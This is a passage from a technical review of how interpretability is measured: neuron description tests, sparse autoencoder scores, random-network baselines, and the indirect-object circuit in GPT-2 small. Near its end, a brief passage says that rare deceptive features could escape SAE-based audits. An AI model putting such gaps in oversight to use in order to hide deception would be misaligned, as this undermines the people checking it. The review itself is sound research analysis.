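In the other three dense families, the share also falls with size while the number rises, from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3, from 45,000 to 105,000 in OLMo, and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite. The increases differ between families partly because the range of model sizes does. The largest Gemma 3 model is a hundred times the size of the smallest, compared with only four times in Granite. For each doubling in model size, the number rises by about 58% in Gemma 3 and just under 20% in Granite, so it grows more slowly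 than the model in both families.

The average neuron in larger models matters on a smaller fraction of tokens, as we would expect if neurons in those models are more specialised. This could support the view that larger models are cleaner. But accounting for a single prediction in them requires reading twenty times as many neurons, which could support the opposite view.

These data can't settle the matter, because the experiment doesn't test what each neuron means. Suppose a small model has ten neurons and uses one of them, "car", on the word "convertible". A large model has 200 neurons and uses five on the same word, for open roofs, sports cars, summer, luxury and driving. The share of neurons used falls from 10% to 2.5%, while the number rises from one to five. Every neuron in this example is perfectly readable, but the figures could be the same if every neuron were an arbitrary mixture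 of meanings. The measurements therefore don't fully support the title of inneratom-ai's post, and the falling share doesn't prove that large models are clean either.

Setting the budget as a percentage of the loss also holds larger models to a somewhat tighter standard, because they usually have a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0 and 0.087 for one with a loss of 3.0. The tighter limit probably adds slightly to the number of neurons the large model appears to need.

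Another result in the same study may be more troubling for Goodfire's case. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But if the router sends only food words to an expert, any neuron in it will seem to be about food. To see how much the router's sorting contributes, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was not one of the two models, and its router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the objection may not apply to it, but someone should run the same check on it.

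### One mode, or mostly one

Even if a model relies mainly on strong activations, each neuron's strong activations might still be a mix of unrelated cases. To address this, Tigges and colleagues focus on what a neuron does each time it fires and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They trace the subcircuit around each firing, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output, and group firings with similar subcircuits into modes. One of their neurons has a mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

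They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the rest. This is more cautious than the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They also weight modes by effect, which changes the count. If the Colorado mode accounts for 97% of a neuron's effect and the tornado mode for 3%, the neuron has one dominant mode, although a list of its meanings would have two entries. This weighting is reasonable for explaining what the neuron does on ordinary text, but less reassuring to someone worried about what it does in the rare 3%.

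Grouping depends on a threshold for how similar two things must be, and if the threshold is lenient enough, anything will appear to have one mode. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as baselines. A random direction is a weighted mix of the layer's neurons, say 0.3 of one, −0.5 of another and so on. It has strong activations that an analyst can trace and group as they would a neuron's, but there is no particular reason to expect the network to use the direction as a unit.

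Suppose, to use invented percentages, that the method finds a dominant mode in 80% of neurons. If it also finds one in 75% of random directions, the 80% mostly reflects the method, or perhaps that any direction's most extreme activations tend to come from similar text. If it finds one in only 10% of random directions, neurons are special. The same comparison would be useful for Cammarata's estimates, since Sharkey and colleagues warned that people also find plausible meanings in arbitrary directions. Comparing neurons with directions found by searching, as OpenAI's team did in 2023, is a much harder test than comparing them with directions picked at random.

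### Four tests of a description

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote each description from a few of the passages that activated the neuron most. Tigges and colleagues instead had agents, language models that can plan and run experiments, investigate each neuron before describing it. The researchers then gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested them by detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis.

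**Detection** tests whether the judge can predict from the description that a neuron will fire somewhere in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a real prediction, but random text is easy to rule out, so even an overly broad description can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado and its description is "places in the United States". In a test with 50 passages about Colorado and 50 random ones, two of which mention another American state, the judge is right about all 50 Colorado passages and 48 of the others, for an accuracy of 98%. If the experimenter keeps the same neuron and description but replaces the random passages with 50 about Utah and Texas, the judge says that the neuron will fire on all of them, and its accuracy drops to 50%.

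Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also about 5,000 that don't. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct. A judge with 95% accuracy on a test full of activating passages can therefore have a precision on ordinary text far below the 0.64 that Huang and colleagues found disappointing. We can't compare the two figures without knowing how often the neuron fires in each test.

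**Mode classification** tests whether a judge can use a description to tell which of a neuron's modes a firing belongs to. An analyst who can predict that a neuron will fire may still not know which role it is playing. A description of the Colorado neuron that never mentioned tornadoes would do well at detection, since nearly all the activating passages are about Colorado, but classifying its firings requires a description that separates the two modes. The test can therefore reveal failures that an average over firings can hide, though it assumes that the modes are the right groups.

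**Simulation** is the most informative of the four. The judge uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the experimenters put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. Where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values recovered 73% of the damage that ablation does, as a proportion of the most that could be restored. In outline,

share recovered = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated values) / (largest reduction in loss that the test allows)

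This measure is similar to OpenAI's ablation score from 2023. Correlation counts errors of the same size equally, whereas under this measure a wrong prediction lowers the description's score a lot if the model was relying on the neuron at that point and only a little if it wasn't.

A reader also needs to know how much of the loss increase a perfect description could reverse. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and even a perfect description could lower it by only 0.008, perhaps because the weak activations stay at zero. A description that recovers 73% of that 0.008 recovers 0.0058, or 58% of the original increase. The 73% figure is the fairer measure of the description, while the 58% figure is closer to how much of the neuron's effect the analyst has captured.

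For **input synthesis**, the judge uses only the description to write new text that activates the neuron. Its texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a judge that misunderstood what drives a neuron would be unlikely to exceed the corpus maximum. But the test doesn't check whether a description is complete. A judge that knows only about the Colorado mode can write about Denver, Boulder and the Rockies and get a very high activation, even though the neuron also responds to tornadoes. A description can therefore pass with poor recall, which is where the 2023 descriptions were weakest.

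Together, the tests make it much harder to dismiss the new descriptions as made up to fit the strongest examples, but they don't measure the share of neurons explained. The 95% is a share of judgements about passages, and the 73% is a share of restorable damage. An average recovery of 73% could mean that nearly every description recovers about 73%, or that roughly three quarters recover everything and the rest nothing. To turn these results into component coverage, the experimenters would have to set a pass mark for each neuron and count how many reach it. The results also don't fill the two missing cells in the comparison of the 2023 and 2026 counts, because those cells are for GPT-2 XL.

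### What a neuron adds to the output

Oddly for a causal test, a description can pass the simulation test even if it contains nothing about the neuron's effects. It only has to be right about when the neuron fires and how strongly. If the judge predicts an activation of 8, the experimenters set the neuron to 8, and the model's own later layers compute the effects.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from the effects instead. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and published it on 23 November. Their approach uses the fact that a neuron always writes to the same place. In a gated block, a neuron's activation is

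a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the list of numbers that the block receives, g and u are lists of weights that training has fixed, and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector w is the neuron's own column of the matrix that closes the block. The text changes a, but it never changes w. When the gate is open (g · h is well above zero), the sign of u · h decides whether the neuron adds something in the direction of w or in the opposite direction.

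Shone and Dunlap read these output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes to the answer by adding "John", both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the Gospel of John. Someone who saw only the inputs would have good reason to call the neuron polysemantic, because the two subjects are otherwise unrelated. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, which was linked to the next word "boat", was a similar case.

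The number of roles such a neuron has depends on whether the analyst counts them by its inputs or by its output. The John neuron has two roles when counted by its inputs but only one when counted by its output. Tigges and colleagues use both inputs and outputs to build modes, so their count would depend on how much weight the grouping gives to each.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons are clean. It also isn't comparable to Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles.

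Suppose someone samples 100 firings from each of 1,000 neurons and finds two unrelated concepts in 1,000 of the 100,000 firings, or 1%. Ten neurons might account for all of these by mixing concepts every time they fire, or each of the 1,000 neurons might have done it once. The share of neurons that ever mix concepts would be 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. If the sample includes more firings from neurons that fire often, the rate is an even weaker guide to that share, because a large group of neurons that often mix concepts but seldom fire would barely affect the rate.

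The words "at once" also affect the rate. A neuron that adds "John" when its activation is negative and "tax" when it is positive has a rate of zero because it never adds both on the same occasion, even though an analyst would have to list both concepts to describe it. The Colorado neuron could also have a rate of zero, if its two modes never operate together.

The rate per occasion is more useful for some purposes, such as tracing how a model reached a particular answer. That work depends on what each neuron added to the answer, and at a rate of 1%, few contributions are likely to mix two meanings. But if the 1% applied to the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token, nearly 2,900 contributions to that one prediction would be mixed.

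Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This suggests a more charitable interpretation of Huang and colleagues' failure to find causal mediators. Changing one neuron at a time may have little effect even if each neuron has a readable role, because the others still carry the fact.

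An accurate description of a neuron should also help people choose neurons for a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, selecting them by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. These comparisons use baselines that matter in practice, which most neuron percentages lack. But the selected neurons were the most promising ones for each task, so their success is weak evidence about the average neuron.

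The studies differ in what they count as well as in how strict they are:

| Study | Unit | Test | Baseline or reference case | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Neuron in BERT | Whether the top sentences show the same pattern in every dataset | One pattern, if the meaning is stable | 2.5 patterns on average across four datasets |
| Huang and colleagues | Neuron in GPT-2 XL, from the best-explained 0.6% | Whether the neuron activates on the strings that fit its description | 1 on both scores, for a perfect description | Precision 0.64, recall 0.50 |
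| Huang and colleagues | Neuron in GPT-2 XL | Whether the neuron carries the described concept to the output | No change in the output | No evidence that it does |
| Tigges and colleagues | Expert neuron on one token | Keep the strongest 320 of 4,096 in each layer | The full model | Loss rises by 2.9% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron | Group strong firings by subcircuit | Random directions | One mode, or one dominant mode, in the majority |
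| Tigges and colleagues | Passage | Detection | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron's strong activations | Simulation | The ablated neuron, and the most that could be restored | 73% of restorable damage recovered |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron | Input synthesis | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens | Exceeded |
| inneratom-ai | Neuron on one token, in Gemma 3 | Keep as few as possible while the loss rises by no more than 2.9% | The full model | 37.9% falling to 21.5%, or 14,000 rising to 286,000 |
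| Shone and Dunlap | One neuron's contribution on one occasion | Whether it adds two unrelated concepts at once | Zero, if neurons never mix concepts | About 1% or fewer |

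## How much of a model's activity do sparse autoencoders account for?

Counting neurons assumes that neurons are the right parts to count. Researchers who doubt this often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features instead. A good SAE might account for 85% of the variance in a layer or recover 98% of a model's loss. These scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, and some are nearly as high for an untrained network, so they measure how much someone has explained less directly than they seem to.

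### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE takes the activation vector x from one place in a model, often the residual stream at a chosen layer. Its encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers, z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and the function f keeps most latents at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features. In the standard design, training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

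‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using latents, proportional to the sum of their values, and λ sets its strength. Some newer designs, such as TopK, have no such penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents on each token. Training does not use any information about concepts. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few latents is to use the same directions as the model.

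The three concepts at 120 degrees to each other show how this can work. Suppose each latent measures x along one of the three directions, and f turns negative values into zero. When one concept is present at full strength, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so f removes the two negative values and the reconstruction is perfect. When two concepts are present at full strength, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The reconstruction then points in the right direction but is only half as long as it should be, which is why SAEs need concepts to be sparse.

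Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents to rebuild the 2,304 numbers at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Between 80 and 320 latents were active on a typical token, depending on the setting. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

### Two definitions of variance explained

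The most common score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained. Korznikov and colleagues use the conventional definition, a ratio of totals:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over all inputs. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. The other version calculates a ratio for each input first and then averages:

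1 − average of (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²)

Suppose there are two inputs. The first has a squared distance from the average of 100, and the SAE's squared error on it is 10. The second has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 3. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives 13/104, so the SAE explains 87.5% of the variance. The second definition averages the two inputs' separate ratios, 0.10 and 0.75, which gives 0.425, so the SAE explains 57.5%.

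Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, got nonsensical results when he compared his own calculations with published SAE scores. Josh Engels pointed out that the definitions differed. Heimersheim had used the ratio of totals, while SAELens and SAEBench, two common software tools for SAE research, used the average of ratios. Heimersheim found that the two versions were roughly proportional across the SAEs he checked, so they will usually rank SAEs in the same order, but a score from one definition can't be compared directly with a score from the other.

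His experiment also provides a baseline for variance explained. He grouped the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, into clusters with k-means and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, depending on the layer and the number of clusters. Basic SAEs explain a similar share, and better ones often exceed 90%. K-means does not decompose activations into features, and it uses only one cluster centre per token, where an SAE might use a hundred features.

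Heimersheim called the clustering baseline a weekend experiment and didn't consider it evidence for or against SAEs, but it does affect how impressive a high share of explained variance is. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), each of Anthropic's three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained about 85% on Gemma-2-2B. Since nobody ran the clustering baseline on those activations, we can't tell how much of either figure depends on having found features.

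### What loss recovered leaves out

Like the correlation score for neurons, variance explained ignores how much each error matters to the model. To measure that, researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers run, and see how much the loss rises. They usually report

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the SAE) / (ablated loss − model's loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 with the SAE inserted. Setting the activations to zero instead raises the loss to 12, and setting them to their average raises it to 5. Measured against zero ablation, the SAE recovers (12 − 3.2)/(12 − 3.0), or 98%, of the loss. Measured against mean ablation, it recovers (5 − 3.2)/(5 − 3.0), or 90%.

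Comparing an SAE with zero ablation is a very lenient test in the residual stream, because every later layer depends on the stream. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a zero-ablation loss of 12 is worse than guessing uniformly. An SAE can close most of the gap between that loss and the original model's and still lose much of the model's ability to predict text.

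Another way to state the damage is to ask how much computing it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, an assumption chosen only for illustration, the answer is

(3.0 / 3.2)^(1/0.05) = 0.9375²⁰ ≈ 0.28

With the SAE inserted, the model performs like one trained on about 28% of the compute.

| Measure of the same SAE | Result |
|---|---|
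| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 98% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 90% |
| Rise in loss | 6.7% |
| Equivalent training compute | 28% |

The last figure is easier to interpret, but it depends on the assumed relationship between loss and compute. With an exponent of 0.1, it would be 52%. With an exponent of 0.05 and an irreducible loss of 1.5, the formula would apply only to the loss above 1.5, and the result would be (1.5/1.7)²⁰, or 8%. Anyone who reports a compute equivalent therefore needs a scaling curve measured on models similar to the one under study.

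*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that inserting a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 gave it the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, describes smooth improvement as SAEs get larger, so a bigger one would presumably do better. A loss-recovered figure in the high nineties would give the impression that the SAE preserved much more of GPT-4's performance than the 10% figure suggests.

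The same conversion applies to the neuron results. Goodfire's sparsity test, which kept 7.8% of the expert neurons, raised the loss by 2.9%. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, that small increase would correspond to training with 56% of the compute, a reduction of nearly half.

Older loss-recovered figures are also hard to compare with newer ones. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported 79% for an SAE with about 4,000 features, trained on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. The baseline was zero ablation here too, but the researchers zeroed only the MLP's output. Information could still pass around the MLP, so this damaged the model less than zeroing the whole residual stream would. A score of 79% against this baseline may therefore be a better result than 95% against a zeroed residual stream.

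Each of these scores also applies to only one place in the model. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and an SAE at layer 12 covers the activations there but not the computation before or after them. Inserting an SAE at every layer would feed each one the errors of those before it, and the single-layer scores don't measure how fast those errors would build up.

### The share of features that people can interpret

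A reconstruction can be accurate even if nobody can tell what a single latent represents. Researchers therefore report a separate score, which in its simplest form is

share interpretable = latents that a rater can explain / latents the rater examined

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a human rater scored features much higher than neurons without knowing which were which. More recent work mostly uses language models as raters. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE and had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. Another run of the model then used the description to classify 100 new passages by whether they activated the latent, which half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the standard SAE, compared with 0.50 for chance.

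Like Goodfire's 95% detection accuracy for neurons, this 0.90 is a share of judgements, not of latents. Korznikov and colleagues also excluded dead latents, which almost never activate. This made little difference in their SAEs, where only 0.1% of latents were dead, but it can make a large difference in others. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest of Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, so a share of its live features is very different from a share of all its features.

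Two SAEs' scores can also differ by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, and he calculated that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The test is therefore precise, but its scores could still be consistently too high or too low.

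If an SAE explains 85% of the variance and raters can explain 90% of its latents, we can't multiply the two scores and conclude that the raters understand 77% of the activity. The other 10% of latents may fire most strongly, in which case they could account for most of the reconstruction. To get a combined figure, a researcher would have to remove the latents without a good description, run the model with the remaining ones, and measure the loss again.

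### What is in the part that an SAE misses?

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂, is the SAE's error, sometimes called dark matter. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. The error is therefore not just random noise, which would be harmless to ignore. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

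The predictable half could contain features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, which more latents might capture. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the other half, and an SAE trained on it did worse. That half also accounted for its proportional share of the rise in loss, so it isn't just noise with no effect on the model's predictions. Larger SAEs may therefore still miss important activity that this method can't easily describe.

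With a real model, nobody can check which features an SAE misses, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active in each example, and some were thousands of times more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with one latent for each true direction. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

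The SAEs had found the common directions and missed the rare ones. Finding the common ones reduces the average error more, because a direction that appears in one example out of a hundred contributes far more to that error than one that appears in one out of a hundred thousand. As a result, SAEs can explain 71% of the variance while finding 8% of the concepts.

One SAE design missed almost all the directions even when Korznikov and colleagues made them equally common. It found only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance, while TopK found 99.9% of them. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to language models, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike the concepts in real text. But the test does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, so good reconstruction isn't enough to show that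 its features are correct.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A more basic check is to apply an SAE to an untrained network. If the scores are about as high as for a trained network, they can't show that the SAE has found what the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three kinds of random network. One was Pythia before its first training step. They made the other two by replacing trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one they replaced all the weights, and in the other they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

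Another control, on which SAEs should score poorly, kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, so "dog" was never represented the same way twice. If an SAE scored well even here, the scoring method itself would have to be broken.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

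In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the failing control was close to chance. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in variance explained than either was to the control. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns in the models where they trained the SAEs for longer or used different settings.

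This result doesn't affect loss recovered, because a random network's predictions are terrible whether it receives the real activations or the SAE's version, so comparing the two makes no sense. The control is therefore relevant to variance explained and automated descriptions, but the compute-equivalent figure for GPT-4 still measures something that only a trained model has.

A random network can get a high score because its activations still carry recognizable information about its input. The token "trainers" always enters as the same vector, and fixed random weights turn that vector into a distinctive pattern at later layers, which an SAE can learn to detect. In the untrained Pythia, Heap and colleagues found one latent for "trainers" and another for "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, because a description like "fires on the word papers" predicts almost everything the latent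 does.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. At 6.9 billion parameters, only the trained network had latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

An average score can hide differences in what the latents respond to. Suppose every latent in a trained network responds to a moderately abstract idea and has an accuracy of 0.85. In a random network, suppose 70% of latents respond to a single word and score 0.95, while the rest respond to a jumble of things and score 0.62. Both networks average 0.85, but most people would say that only the trained one contains anything worth explaining.

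### Does the control discredit SAEs?

The result reminded some readers of a brain-imaging study that appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a discussion on LessWrong, most of the replies blamed the scoring instead of the SAEs. One commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to describe automatically. They had also found a feature in a trained model that responded to a token's position in the text, and argued that no SAE would find one like it in a random network.

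This commenter also noted that Anthropic had already used this control in 2023, when it trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features fired on single tokens such as "file" and "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. This supports the view that a person can tell trained and random networks apart by reading their features, even if average scores don't show the difference. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that high average scores aren't enough to prove that SAEs learn anything from trained models.

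A more basic concern is that SAE features may not match the variables a network uses. A commenter on another LessWrong discussion imagined a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers specify. An SAE trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because these combinations are common in the data. Those features would predict the activations, but the later layers would have no separate representation of a giraffe. Given the right fifty numbers, the network would draw a unicorn, for which the SAE might have no feature.

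Another commenter replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of unrelated things. A model completing a Latin sentence has no use for the variables it needs for drawing animals, so most of its variables are inactive at any time, and an SAE that looks for sparse features is more likely to find them. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what activations probably look like, and the scores on random networks show why it needs a test that depends on the model's own computation.

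### Stricter random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues built their baselines from the trained language model instead of a random network, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In the first version, they fixed the decoder, so every feature was a random direction. In the second, they fixed the encoder's directions, so what each latent responded to was largely random. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

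| Score | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they appear, because the baseline with the highest scores, the soft-frozen SAE, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction that training chooses. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can align its features with something in the data far better than chance would.

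The fully frozen versions, which are a cleaner test, explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. About 30% of latents with a frozen encoder had an interpretability score above 0.7. On the fact-changing test, the frozen versions scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. So learning the directions improves those scores. It helped less with predicting a concept from one latent, and at one setting a frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

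Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It also seems possible to design scores that distinguish trained SAEs from random controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar test on CLIP, a model that connects images and text. It compares trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The scores that match latents to concepts people had labelled in the images fell sharply for both controls. One existing score hardly changed, and another worked on one set of images but failed on a set of bird images. Matching requires people to choose the concepts in advance, so the scores leave out any real feature that nobody thought to label.

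### How much would be enough?

Even a perfect baseline does not settle how high a score should be. The 2023 LessWrong dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is still one of the clearest arguments about this. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that existing work explained too little of what models do, while Neel Nanda defended a more hopeful view.

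The sceptics mainly argued that the easy parts of language account for most of the reduction in loss. Suppose an ablated model has a loss of 10, a modern model has a loss of 2.0, and a small, old model has a loss of 3.3. On the usual scale, the old model recovers (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 2.0), or 84%, of the modern model's performance. An explanation could therefore recover 84% while covering only grammar and common phrases, and none of the abilities that make the modern model useful or dangerous.

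One estimate, offered with the caveat that the numbers needed checking, was that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against a baseline of simple word statistics, would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt suggested a threshold of around 99% for large models and proposed placing the remaining loss on a training-compute curve, as OpenAI did for its sparse autoencoder the following year.

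Actual explanations were far below that. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, and the participants thought that replacing a model's induction heads with code that did exactly this would recover perhaps 10–20% of the heads' effect on the loss. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that reduces the probability of repeating earlier words. Restricting the head to that job preserved 77% of its effect, but restricting it to a more specific account of how it did the job preserved only 30–40%.

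Nanda found the point about GPT-3.5 compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He argued that much of the difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't. If so, an average over all text is the wrong measure, and a partial explanation could be valuable if it covered those places. He also suspected that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablations, which put the model in states it doesn't normally encounter. The sceptics saw little reason to blame the ablations, since the explanation could simply be wrong.

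His reply is a good reason not to demand 99% of everything, but a low percentage still isn't reassuring, because an average can't show whether an explanation covers the crucial places. The participants discussed a more direct test. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that solved 40% would have to include some of what GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3.5. The sceptics expected passing this test to be about as hard as explaining 98% of ordinary text, because so much of the model contributes to writing code.

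The standard needed also depends on the purpose. Nanda agreed that listing all of a model's features and concluding that none was deceptive would require a very high standard, perhaps 99.9%. A deceptive feature could well be rare, and rare features are the kind that the SAEs in the artificial test missed. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a particular request may need a much lower standard.

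In the comments, one reader suggested working repeatedly on whatever remained unexplained until 99% was explained. Another replied that researchers had tried this and had to include so much of the model that the explanation was no longer sparse. The second commenter thought better methods would help but that some of the mess was probably real. OpenAI's 10% for GPT-4 is weaker evidence that better methods would help than it might seem, because it came from an SAE at a single layer, before anyone had described most of its 16 million latents.

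## How much of a single behaviour does a circuit explain?

Explaining one behaviour is a much smaller job than recovering 99% of a model's performance on all text, and researchers have reported high scores for it. The best-known case is a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found that it keeps 87% of the full model's performance on this task. Other researchers have since scored the same circuit at 99% and at close to 150%.

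### Choosing between two names

In the indirect object identification task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (the indirect object) instead of "John" (the subject). Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. A difference of d makes the right name eᵈ times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable, and it scores the right name higher on 99.3% of prompts.

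This measure compares only the two names. The right name gets an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small completes 79.7% of such prompts correctly. A circuit could therefore account for the whole logit difference without explaining why the model sometimes ranks another word above both names.

The circuit works in three main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary". Four other classes of heads assist with these steps, stand in for the name movers, or make the right answer less likely. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

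The circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. They also left every MLP block running when they tested the circuit. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on a large part of the network that it doesn't include.

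### Three tests of a circuit

**Faithfulness** measures how well the circuit does the task without the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

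Dividing one score by the other assumes that a circuit with nothing in it would score zero. The more general formula subtracts the score of the fully ablated model:

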